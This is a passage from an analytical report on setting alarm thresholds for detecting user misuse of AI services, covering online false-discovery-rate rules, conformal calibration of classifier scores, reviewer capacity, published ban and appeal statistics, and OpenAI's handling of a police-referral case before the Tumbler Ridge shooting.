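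Newer work extends these rules in ways that may suit account monitoring. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) presents methods meant to detect more under the same kind of guarantee. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) covers evidence that keeps accumulating after an item enters the stream, as evidence about an account does.

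The next table gives the conditions under which each guarantee holds at a 10% target. "Valid on its own" means valid on average over all histories.

| Rule | What it assumes about benign traffic | What it keeps at or below 10% | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Each p-value is valid on its own | Chance of any false alarm | At any time, including data-dependent stopping times |
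| LORD++ | P-values are independent of each other and of the misuse | FDR | At fixed times |
| LORD++ | Each p-value is valid given past alarms | Marginal FDR | At fixed times, and at stopping times with a known latest date |
| Delayed LORD++ | Each p-value is independent of all but the last L | Marginal FDR | At fixed times, and at stopping times with a known latest date that ignore the last L results |
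| Delayed LORD++ | As above, and dependence is positive | FDR | At fixed times, and under some stopping rules, such as stopping after a set number of alarms |
| LOND | Dependence is positive | FDR | At fixed times |
| Corrected LOND | Each p-value is valid on its own | FDR | At any time, including data-dependent stopping times |
| e-LOND and online e-BH | Each e-value averages at most one | FDR | At any time, including data-dependent stopping times |

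Uncorrected LOND has a looser limit at data-dependent stopping times. Fischer and colleagues prove that under positive dependence this limit is α × (1 + log(1/α)), or 33% for a target of 10%. They also show that this kind of loss can occur in online BH, their p-value version of the same idea, even when all the p-values are independent.

### Counting a template once

Before applying any of these rules, a company can remove some dependence by treating all copies of a template as one unit. Under LORD++, 100,000 false alarms from one template would add about 10,000 to the alarm budget, which would allow that many more false alarms. If the company counts them as one alarm, they add at most 0.1. A reviewer can also judge the whole group by reading one copy.

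When requests are grouped by template, the false-positive rate applies to templates, so a rate of 0.05% does not limit the share of requests refused in any particular month. One false alarm can still block all 100,000 of a business's requests. The company could give large groups more weight in the budget, but it would have to fix the weights and the groups without looking at the scores. If it merged only requests that had already raised alarms, it would reduce the number of alarms but not the number of tests, and the error rate would no longer describe either the alarms or the tests.

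Copies of a template may also differ in a field that each customer fills in, and one customer's text may be harmful when the rest are not. The classifier therefore still has to score every copy, and the company should group only copies with trivial differences. That rule would not group the novelist's questions, which are each worded differently. Grouping by account would combine them, but it would also count a persistent misuser's separate requests as a single case.

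## Alert volume, calibration and changing traffic

Every method so far assumes accurate p-values, but a classifier produces only scores. A company has to convert these scores to p-values using a sample of its own benign traffic, and the size, purity and age of that sample limit which thresholds it can use.

### From scores to p-values

The company first scores n benign interactions, which form the calibration set. A new interaction's p-value then depends on its rank among them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a formula that, for scores where higher means more suspicious, becomes

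p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration scores match or exceed an interaction's score, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. The formula works because a new benign interaction is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores.

An interaction that scores higher than all n benign examples in the calibration set gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million needs about a million benign examples. One in a billion, the lowest threshold in the rule by Rebjock and colleagues, needs about a billion, which is all the example deployment's traffic for ten days. If the set is too small for the threshold, no alarm is possible, however extreme the interaction. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) proves this, including for thresholds made strict by a correction for many tests.

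Budget rules reach this limit almost immediately. With a million calibration examples and the earlier settings, the LORD++ threshold drops below the smallest possible p-value about 1,750 interactions, or 1.5 seconds, after launch. The chance of an alarm by then is about 2.5%, and if there is none, the rule never raises one. Calibrating on a full day of traffic would extend the 1.5 seconds to about two minutes.

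### One calibration set for every test

Like the basic session threshold of Schirmer and colleagues, these p-values are valid only on average over possible calibration sets, but a company may use a single set for months. Suppose it sets its threshold at the highest of a million benign scores. The false-positive rate is then one in a million on average, but it is higher than that for 37% of possible sets and above three in a million for 5%. In the worked deployment, that means an average of 100 false alarms a day, with a 5% chance that the company's set produces more than 300 a day until the next recalibration.

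Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for all but a small share of calibration sets, and the user chooses that share. These p-values detect fewer anomalies than the ordinary ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that offers both kinds. For a single threshold, the formula from the section on sessions shows that it takes about three million examples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most one in a million.

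A threshold can still exceed its false-alarm limit if the examples used to set it are unlucky. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, used 150 pictures of flawless parts to set thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. For one detector of flaws in magnetic tiles, the rate averaged 7.5% over three random splits of the data but reached 12.3% in one of them.

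Bates and colleagues also calculate that sharing a calibration set gives any two benign p-values a correlation of 1/(n + 2), or about one in a million here. Even this small correlation matters because the worked deployment runs 100 million tests a day against the same set. By the variance formula from the previous section, the standard deviation of the daily number of false alarms is about 100, instead of 10 for independent tests.

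This dependence is positive, so the Benjamini–Hochberg method's average guarantee still holds. But it causes too many false alarms in Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool many p-values into one test of whether anything is wrong. With a 5% limit and three times as many tests as calibration examples, Bates and colleagues put the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test at 20.5%. With 100 times as many, the ratio of one day of the worked deployment's traffic to a million calibration examples, their formula gives about 43%. A company that pools its traffic to look for a campaign would need a stricter cutoff.

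### Misuse in the benign sample

A random million interactions from the example deployment would contain about ten cases of misuse, so the top score would usually belong to one of them. If the company used that score as its threshold, a new case of misuse would have only about a one in eleven chance of outscoring the ten earlier ones. The classifier would then catch roughly 90 cases a day, instead of the 428 it catches at an actual false-alarm rate of one in a million.

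Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found the same pattern on nine datasets. Hidden outliers usually made thresholds too strict, which lowered detection but did not add false alarms. Deleting the highest scores without reading them makes the threshold too loose and adds false alarms. If the company deleted its top 100 scores, about 92 would be benign in the bell-curve model. A threshold at the highest remaining score would then have a false-positive rate of over 90 in a million, and the service would raise about 9,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

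Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label only the highest-scoring interactions and removing only the confirmed outliers. In this example, reading 100 interactions would find about eight of the ten cases. The other two score too low to affect a threshold set at the top. So in a set of a million benign examples, people need to read carefully only those near the top, though reviewers may disagree about what counts as misuse.

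### The Iris Cyber Probe

Even a large, clean calibration set represents only the traffic it came from. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues), published by the AI company Reflection AI in November 2026, shows how much this can matter. It describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a small network with about 350,000 parameters. The probe reads the activations of Reflection's Beam model at every token and keeps a running memory of the session, so an earlier message can affect the score of a later one.

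The researchers divided recorded agent sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each passage as harmful or harmless. The probe flagged a session if any passage's score crossed a threshold. They set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set, and did not change them afterwards. On new sessions from the same mix of sources, the probe flagged 5.44% of the benign ones. It detected 94.1% of harmful sessions and 93.1% of harmful passages.

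With the same thresholds, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. The table compares kinds of benign traffic and includes a stricter setting that aimed for 1%.

| Benign sessions | Flagged at the 5% setting | Flagged at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding (SWE-chat) | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| Synthetic red-teaming campaign | 2.48% | 0.21% |
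| All test sources together | 5.44% | 0.98% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% | 1.32% |
| Conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.64% | 3.61% |
| Agent sessions from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.30% | 1.75% |

The Gray Swan figure at the 5% setting is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points. Even without it, the highest rate in that column is 17 times the lowest. The probe would flag 56,000 of the worked deployment's 10 million daily sessions if they were all like SWE-chat, and 544,000 if they were all like the test set.

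The validation sessions were deliberately challenging, so the error here gave ordinary programmers fewer false alarms than planned. But a threshold stricter than necessary misses more misuse. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and only 65.0% of harmful passages. A company that calibrated on ordinary coding and then sold the service to security firms would get more false alarms than planned. Even within a single benchmark, Gao's thresholds flagged nearly 20% of benign test cases, against a limit of 10%.

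Half of the study's test sessions had fewer than about 19,000 tokens, while the longest coding session had 1.02 million. Among coding sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the probe flagged a smaller share than two simpler probes did. But it flagged only about 18 coding sessions across all six length groups, too few to establish a trend. In the synthetic campaign, every monitor became worse at separating harmful from harmless passages as more text came before them. Short and long sessions also differed in content, so Alfano and colleagues don't attribute these results to length alone.

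### When the model or the traffic changes

A new model, product or group of users changes the scores of benign traffic while the threshold stays the same. Suppose that security professionals begin to use the deployment in the worked example and send 1% of its traffic, and that 1% of their harmless requests are wrongly flagged and refused, 20 times the usual rate. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 0.05% to about 0.06%, which a busy team might not notice, even though the new users account for 17% of all false alarms.

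Strict thresholds are more sensitive to shifts in benign scores. If all benign scores in the bell-curve model rose by a fifth of a standard deviation, a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.0005 would produce twice as many false alarms, one set for one in a million 2.6 times as many, and one set for one in a billion 3.4 times as many. Budget rules tend to use the strictest thresholds, so they need the most frequent recalibration and the most data for it.

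Replacing the model is a bigger change because a probe reads one model's activations, and another model's activations may mean something different. The company usually has to retrain the probe as well as recalibrate it. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured the effect of keeping an old threshold in a question-answering system. The system returns every candidate answer that scores below a threshold. A miss occurs when the correct answer scores above it, much as a false alarm occurs when a benign interaction scores above a monitor's threshold. The target miss rate was 10%. After a switch to a weaker model, the miss rate was 9.9% when the threshold was set with fresh calibration data and 16.4% when it was set with the old model's scores.

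Frequent recalibration has its own risk, because each new calibration set may be an unlucky one. If a company is 95% confident in each of 100 independent recalibrations, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is wrong. Dubey and Huo charge all of them to a single budget instead. One schedule gives recalibration number r a share of

6 × budget / (π² × r²)

As in alpha-spending, the shares never add up to more than the budget. With a budget of 5%, the first share allows a 3.0% probability of error, the tenth 0.03%, and the hundredth 0.0003%.

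A high-traffic deployment can collect the data for this extra confidence fairly quickly. For a limit of one in a million, the first recalibration needs about 3.5 million benign examples and the hundredth needs about 12.7 million. The deployment in the worked example handles 12.7 million in about three hours, but a specialised product with 10,000 requests a day would need three and a half years. It would have to accept a looser limit or borrow calibration data from other traffic.

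The company must choose the new model or classifier before it draws the calibration data, and must count every attempt against the budget, even one it discards. Otherwise it could keep drawing samples until one gave a convenient threshold.

Between recalibrations, Dubey and Huo run an e-process, the running bet described earlier, on the claim that the error rate has risen above its certified limit b. It starts with one dollar, and each interaction multiplies the total by

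1 + λ × (M − b)

where λ is the stake and M is one for an error and zero otherwise. When the total reaches a preset level, such as 40 dollars, the monitor raises a drift alarm, which is a warning about the threshold and not about any user. With a level of 40, the chance of ever raising a false drift alarm is at most 2.5% plus the calibration budget. The bet continues through every recalibration without starting over. In replays of recorded model scores with a total budget of 5%, the monitor caught all 210 harmful changes within 5,000 questions and raised no alarm in 222 runs without one.

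Dubey and Huo's method requires the right answer to every question it bets on. False alarms are easier to track because an interaction below the threshold can't be a false alarm, so reviewers have to read only the alarms. If the false-positive rate in the worked deployment doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%, a betting test with a well-chosen stake would typically detect the change after about 19 false alarms. One template sent a thousand times could also set off the drift alarm, so the company should count all its copies as one.

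### Reviewers as a queue

Reviewers can read only a limited number of alarms. The table assumes that each reviewer reads for six hours a day, five days a week, and that the team must cover all seven days.

| Minutes per alarm | Reading hours a day for 50,900 alarms | Reviewers employed | Reading hours a day for 1,000 alarms | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 848 | 198 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 2,545 | 594 | 50 | 12 |
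| 15 | 12,725 | 2,969 | 250 | 58 |

One minute might be enough for a single short exchange, while an agent session of 19,000 tokens could easily take 15.

Suppose the company employs 12 reviewers, who together can read 1,000 alarms a day at three minutes each, but keeps its threshold at 0.0005. If they read alarms in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 49,900 a day, and after a month it would take them about four years to clear. If they read a random 1,000 each day, they find about 18 cases of misuse a day.

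Reading the highest scores first makes more sense. In the bell-curve model, the day's top 1,000 alarms contain about 550 cases of misuse and 450 false alarms. The lowest score among them corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in a million. That score is the effective threshold for any action that requires a reviewer, whatever threshold the engineers have configured.

This threshold can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If traffic and misuse both double and the team stays the same size, the share of misuse that the team reads drops from 55% to about 42%. A burst of traffic has the same effect for a day or two. If nobody grouped them, 100,000 alarms from one template would take this team 100 days to read.

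A second model can review some of the alerts, as in the screening cascade, and pass the cases it can't settle to people. Automatic refusals don't have to wait for a reviewer, so the company can use a looser threshold for refusals than for investigations.

### Misuse that nobody reads

Reviewers who read every alarm in the worked deployment would find 900 cases of misuse a day but learn nothing about the 100 that raised no alarm. If a new jailbreak let another 5,000 cases through, the reviewers' figures would stay the same. If the classifier got worse and raised fewer alarms, the figures might even improve, because reviewers would have more time for each alarm.

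Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, describes a similar blind spot in software launches. Once a team uses an automatic score to decide which changes to ship, it stops running the experiments that would show whether the score still predicts success. Schultzberg recommends sending a random fraction of those changes to a full experiment anyway. A company screening for misuse can do the equivalent by reading a random sample of the interactions that raised no alarm. This is easier than running an experiment, as long as the company keeps the transcripts.

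But misuse is so rare that simple random audits find almost none of it. The worked deployment misses about one case per million interactions, so a team that audited 1,000 a day would find one roughly every three years. If the team found no misuse in 3,000 interactions, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 1,000 are misuse. In this traffic, that could still mean almost 100,000 missed cases a day.

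The team can learn more by sampling heavily just below the threshold. In the bell-curve model, about 88 of the 100 missed cases have scores in the top 1% of benign traffic. If the team audited 1,000 interactions a day from that group, it would find a case about every 11 days. Each case found would represent about 950 similar interactions, since the team would read one in 950 of the group.

This kind of sampling can't find the most worrying attacks, which the classifier scores as ordinary. To find those, the company needs a second method that makes different mistakes. For example, a strong model could read a random million interactions a day. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have about 100 false alarms to read each day and might find one real miss alongside them. OpenAI describes a sampling method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to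 find conversations worth evaluating, and something similar might help here. A small, purely random audit is still worth keeping because it also supplies fresh benign examples for the next calibration.

### What the published figures reveal

Companies publish few of the numbers that would show how often they are wrong. Anthropic's public series on account bans may be the most detailed from any AI company. It runs from *Platform Security* (2025) to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

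| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously, or reversed one large batch of errors.

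If Anthropic overturned only mistaken bans, at least 42,000 of the bans it reviewed on appeal were wrong, equal to 0.37% of the number it issued in the first half of 2026. If the people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but some of them surely gave up or opened a new account. The true number could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

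Not every ban results from a misuse alarm. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other reasons, including opening an account from an unsupported location. A user whose harmless request Claude refused does not appear in these figures. Anthropic does separate its reports of child sexual abuse material by detection method. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier. A similar breakdown of bans would be much more informative than the total.

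The European Union's Digital Services Act requires further reports, but they don't fill the gap. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error". It cites a 42% improvement on an internal test of the company's moderation model but gives no false-alarm rate. According to the report, people review most violations that can lead to account termination and handle every appeal. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and counts two actions against one piece of content twice. Its totals therefore measure actions, not people or alarms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

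False alarms can also arrive all at once. OpenAI reported on its status page that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts because of "an issue" and was restoring them. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June 2026. OpenAI's updates did not give the cause or the number of accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a classifier was involved.

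A company could publish a useful error rate without revealing how its classifiers work. It could pick 1,000 bans at random and have reviewers judge them again without knowing the reasons for the first decision. If one ban in ten was wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. At three minutes a case, the review would take 50 hours.

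## Choosing between a fixed threshold and a deployment-wide budget

A company can act on every score above a fixed threshold, so that false alarms grow in step with traffic. Alternatively, it can limit the number of false alarms across the whole service and adjust the threshold to stay within that limit. A fixed threshold seems better for most actions against users, though the main argument for it also implies that the threshold should sometimes change.

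### The case for a fixed threshold

Someone who favours a fixed threshold can argue that it treats identical requests identically, that the company can explain and audit its decisions, that detection does not weaken as the service ages, and that the best rule does not depend on the number of tests. The last claim follows from a single assumption, that the total harm from errors is the sum of the harm from each one.

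Suppose an interaction has probability q of being misuse, given its score and whatever else the company knows. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the harm that an alarm would prevent if the interaction is misuse. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of q × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the probability of misuse is above 1%. If the harms from these errors add up across interactions, each decision affects only its own part of the total. The company therefore minimizes the total by minimizing each part, so the rule is the same for ten interactions as for ten billion. More traffic brings more correct alarms as well as more false ones.

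With the bell curves from earlier sections, the rule gives these results for the worked deployment:

| How bad a missed case is, compared with a false alarm | Cut-off on the probability of misuse | False-positive rate | Misuse caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 0.00000078 | 408 | 78 |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 0.0000077 | 598 | 770 |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 0.000073 | 780 | 7,300 |
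| 999 times as bad | 0.1% | 0.00049 | 899 | 49,500 |

The original false-positive rate of 0.0005 therefore makes sense if a missed case is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is probably far too low if the false alarm is a refused question about pesticides and the missed case is help with a nerve agent. It may be too high for phishing emails, especially if the refused user can get the same text elsewhere, because M counts only harm that the alarm prevents. A company that screens for several harms should have a separate threshold for each.

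### How well the claims hold up

The claim about identical treatment is a strong objection to a rule like LORD++. In the earlier example, the threshold rose from 0.000019 at step 100 to 0.0025 at step 101 because an alarm had just occurred. A request with a p-value of 0.001 would pass at step 100 but be refused at step 101, for reasons unrelated to the person who sent it.

But weighing missed misuse against false alarms fixes the probability of misuse at which a company refuses a request, and the score that matches that probability can change. Suppose a campaign raises misuse tenfold, to 10,000 cases a day. Every score is now more likely to come from misuse, so a 1% probability of misuse corresponds to a lower score. If the company lowers its cut-off to match, the false-positive rate rises from 0.000073 to 0.00049, and false alarms rise from 7,300 a day to 49,000. It would catch about 1,200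 more cases a day than if it had left the cut-off alone, but it would also refuse tens of thousands of harmless requests that would have passed the week before. So two of the four claims conflict whenever the mix of traffic changes, and a company has to decide how much equal treatment it will give up for better detection.

A fixed threshold is easier to explain, and the regulators of English hospitals chose one partly for that reason. Under LORD++, the operator may have to tell a user who appeals that the decision depended on when other people's alarms occurred. The fixed threshold has less of an advantage in auditing, because anyone with a log of past alarms can recompute a LORD++ threshold and reproduce any decision.

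A fixed threshold keeps catching misuse that doesn't change over time. But attackers adapt, and if the threshold never moves, they can try variants until one passes and use it again the next day. Under a budget rule, the threshold for raising an alarm is strictest after a quiet spell, so attackers benefit from waiting. A company has to deal with either problem mainly by retraining the classifier.

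### When costs do not simply add up

The case for a budget assumes that the burden of a false alarm depends on how many other alarms there are. This is clearly true when reviewers are few. If a team can read only 1,000 alarms a day and receives more than that, reading one means leaving another unread.

Economists handle a limit like this by putting a price on whatever is scarce. Let λ be the value of one reading slot, meaning the net harm the team could prevent by giving that slot to the best case still waiting. An alarm is worth raising when q × M exceeds (1 − q) × F + λ, which rearranges to

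q > (F + λ) / (F + M)

All interactions share the same alarm slots, and the same λ applies to each, so the result is again a single cut-off on the probability of misuse. The company can find this cut-off without calculating λ by raising it until the day's alarms fit the available slots.

In the worked deployment, a limit of 1,000 alarms a day puts the cut-off at about 16%. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, one more review slot is worth about 15 false alarms. The company should hire more reviewers if three minutes of a reviewer's time costs less than that. If traffic and misuse both double while the team stays the same size, the cut-off rises to about 48% and the value of a slot roughly triples.

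A false discovery rate (FDR) target is a poor way to keep alarms within what reviewers can handle, because it limits the share of alarms that are false but not the total number of alarms. If a campaign produces 9,000 correct alarms in a day, a 10% target allows 1,000 false ones as well, and a team that can review 1,000 alarms a day needs ten days to read them all. A short-staffed team needs a daily budget that counts all alarms, correct or false.

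Eroding trust is a better argument for an FDR target. Suppose reviewers read carefully only while at least half of their alarms are real, as the studies of steel mills and power stations that Axelsson cited would suggest. Each extra false alarm then lowers the value of all the others. But the best response is still a cut-off on q. Limiting the expected false share to α means that the sum of (1 − q − α) over all alarms can't exceed zero, so a strong alarm creates some room and a weak one uses it up. If k is the price of that room, the rule becomes

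q > (F + k × (1 − α)) / (F + M + k)

When half of all alarms must be correct, the cut-off in the bell-curve model is 13%. This is the fixed threshold from the second section that produces 570 correct and 570 false alarms a day.

Trust also depends on recent experience, which a lifetime FDR doesn't measure. A good average since launch won't reassure a reviewer who has just had a month with many false alarms. The public may not be reacting to error rates at all. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger on learning that the company passed some conversations to the police. They objected to the practice itself, so a lower false-alarm rate might not have calmed them much.

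Some costs rise with repetition. A third mistaken refusal may drive a customer away when the first did not. That is a reason to be more lenient with that customer, but not to tighten the threshold for everyone else.

LORD++ lets an operator choose a precision in advance without labeled data when its p-values are accurate, and this is the remaining argument for a budget. But p-values as small as one in a million are accurate only if the benign sample is clean, and cleaning it requires people to read the top-scoring items. Measuring a fixed threshold's precision takes little labeling. Reviewers can estimate it to within about five percentage points in 20 hours by judging 400 random alarms at three minutes each. Labels for misuse that raised no alarm take much more work to collect, but precision doesn't depend on them.

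### The local false discovery rate

Statisticians have a name for 1 − q. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, define the local false discovery rate (local FDR) as the probability that one specific item is benign, given its score:

local FDR = (1 − π) × f₀ / ((1 − π) × f₀ + π × f₁)

Here π is the base rate, and f₀ and f₁ measure how common the score is among benign interactions and among misuse. The ordinary FDR is the share of false alarms in a list, while the local FDR is the chance that a particular alarm is false, which a person under suspicion has reason to care about. At the threshold that gives 90% precision in the worked deployment, 10% of all alarms are false, but an alarm that barely crosses the threshold has about a 35% chance of being false.

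Scarce calibration data limits how low the estimate of this chance can go. Perets and Mannor calculate it from the number of benign examples that score at least as high as the item. At the worked deployment's base rate, their formula can't give a local FDR below about 9% with a million benign examples, or below 50% with 100,000, even for an interaction that outscores every example. Their method decides on a fixed set of items together, so it would suit a nightly batch of accounts better than refusals.

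Gang, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Structure–Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*, build a budget directly on the local FDR and allow the base rate and the misuse scores to change over time. The budget starts at zero. With a target of 10%, an alarm whose local FDR is 1% adds nine points, and one at 4% adds six. The rule could then raise an alarm at 25%, which would use up all 15 points.

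LORD++ adds the same amount to the budget for every alarm after the first, however weak the evidence. This rule instead adds to the budget when the evidence for an alarm is strong and draws from it when the evidence is weak. An item with a local FDR below the target can always raise an alarm, so the rule can't run out of budget for strong cases.

A second condition stops the rule from using its saved alarm budget on weak cases. The rule sorts a window of recent items by local FDR, lowest first, and takes as many as it can while keeping their average within the target. The local FDR of the first item that doesn't fit becomes a barrier, and a new item must fall below it to raise an alarm. The barrier can move during a burst of misuse, which is how the rule adapts. Gang and colleagues illustrated the value of adapting with 5,000 simulated tests, in which half of the items in four short blocks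 were real signals, compared with 1% elsewhere. When all the distributions were known, ranking by local FDR found more real signals than methods based on p-values while still controlling the FDR.

They also proved that when traffic is stable, the barrier settles at a fixed value. So in stable traffic, a well-designed budget becomes a fixed cut-off on the probability of misuse, the same kind of rule that follows from the cost argument.

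The method assumes that the benign score distribution is known, and the FDR guarantee for the version that estimates everything else holds only in the limit of long streams. Gang and colleagues suggest a window of 1,000 observations for New York taxi data. In the worked deployment, only about one window of that size in 100 would contain any misuse, so the window would have to cover roughly a day. The method avoids alpha-death, but that doesn't help a classifier that can't meet the FDR target, because no item then has a local FDR below the target and the rule never raises an alarm.

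### The same error curve

A classifier's error curve gives its detection rate at each false-positive rate. Choosing a threshold or a budget only sets where on that curve the classifier operates. In simulations by Rebjock and colleagues, budget rules with a floor had about the same curve as fixed thresholds. In simulations by Schirmer and colleagues, the score mattered more than the alarm rule.

A moving threshold can catch fewer cases than a fixed one that raises the same number of false alarms. Suppose a rule spends half the day at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and the other half at one in a billion. In the bell-curve model, it catches about 349 cases and raises 500 false alarms, while a fixed threshold with 500 false alarms catches about 562. The curve of detections against false alarms rises steeply and then flattens, so the rule loses more detections in the strict half of the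 day than it gains in the loose half. Moving the threshold helps only when it follows real changes in the probability of misuse, and a LORD++ threshold follows past alarms, which are a crude guide to that probability.

### Matching the guarantee to the action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes escalating responses to possible violence. Automated systems flag activity, trained staff read it in context, and the company bans users who broke the rules and lets them appeal. A small subset of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Mistakes do more damage at each step, so the same guarantee against them can't suit every step.

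| Action | Unit | Error to bound | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a reply | Interaction | Share of benign interactions refused, overall and for each large group of users | Continuous, with weekly checks |
| Queuing for review | Case, with copies of a template merged | Number of alarms, then the share that are false | One day or shift |
| Suspending an account | Account | Chance that an innocent account loses access | One year |
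| Reporting a person to the police | Person | Chance that this particular person is no threat | Each decision, with a yearly audit |
| Announcing a new campaign | Campaign | Share of announcements that are false | The life of the program |

Refusals are the response best suited to a fixed threshold because they are immediate and mild, and because their total harm comes closest to the sum of the harm from each one. The company should also check the false-alarm rate for separate groups, such as the security professionals in the earlier example.

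Keeping the share of false suspensions low is not enough. If misuse surged, the company could suspend many more innocent people without that share rising. An innocent customer wants to know the chance of losing their account this year, and the company needs a per-account limit to bound that chance.

A lifetime budget suits public announcements. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the ban of a cluster of accounts after an investigation that started from AI-generated social media posts. Such announcements are rare, and nobody has to make them within seconds. If a team examined 100 candidate campaigns without announcing any, LORD++ would require a p-value of 0.000019 or less for the next one, and evidence from hundreds of coordinated accounts could plausibly meet that threshold. The hard part would be computing a valid p-value for coordination.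 For a single investigation with a planned end, error over patience fits better.

### When OpenAI did not call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to report a flagged account to the police. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI's standard for reporting was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company concluded that the account did not meet this standard, and banned it without making a report.

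On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the decision, as DW reported. In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

A different alarm threshold would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. Whether to refer the account then depended on OpenAI's standard for referrals. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed that standard, which no longer requires a user to mention a target, means and timing, and that it would now refer the same account. Detection did fail for a second account the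 attacker had opened, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds.

Because of the change, two people who wrote the same things, one in June 2025 and the other in March 2026, could have been treated very differently. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would re-examine earlier cases under the new standard, but that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

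One terrible miss shows that the old standard could fail, but not where the new one should be. Deciding that requires knowing how many other banned accounts looked equally alarming and led to nothing, and OpenAI's letter doesn't include that number. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argued for openness about these practices rather than more reports to the police.

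OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police and other authorities in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure and no count of arrests or charges. One referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not he is guilty, someone who sees only one side of a conversation is more likely to misjudge it.

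Under the cost rule, if a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a wrongful report, the company should report anyone with at least a 0.1% chance of attacking. Of every 1,000 people reported at that cut-off, 999 would be harmless. Most people would probably reject this. One reason is that a visit from armed police can end very badly, so F, the harm of a wrongful report, is larger than it first seems. Another is that reports use up scarce police time.

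Errors are also impossible to count reliably. If the police intervene and no attack follows, it is unclear whether they prevented one or none was coming. Neither a lifetime FDR nor a fixed threshold means much when nobody can tell which alarms were false, so a case of this kind needs a written risk estimate and a second opinion, and outsiders should later review both.

### A combined design for the worked deployment

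The company in the worked deployment could set its budgets once a quarter, turn each into a fixed threshold, and leave the thresholds alone until the next quarter unless traffic meets a condition the company wrote down in advance.

If managers accept 900,000 mistaken refusals a quarter, or 10,000 a day, the classifier can have a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, it catches about 803 of the day's 1,000 misuse cases in the bell-curve model. An interaction exactly at the threshold has about a 0.7% chance of being misuse, so the budget implies that a missed case is about 143 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If managers find that ratio unreasonable, they should change the budget.

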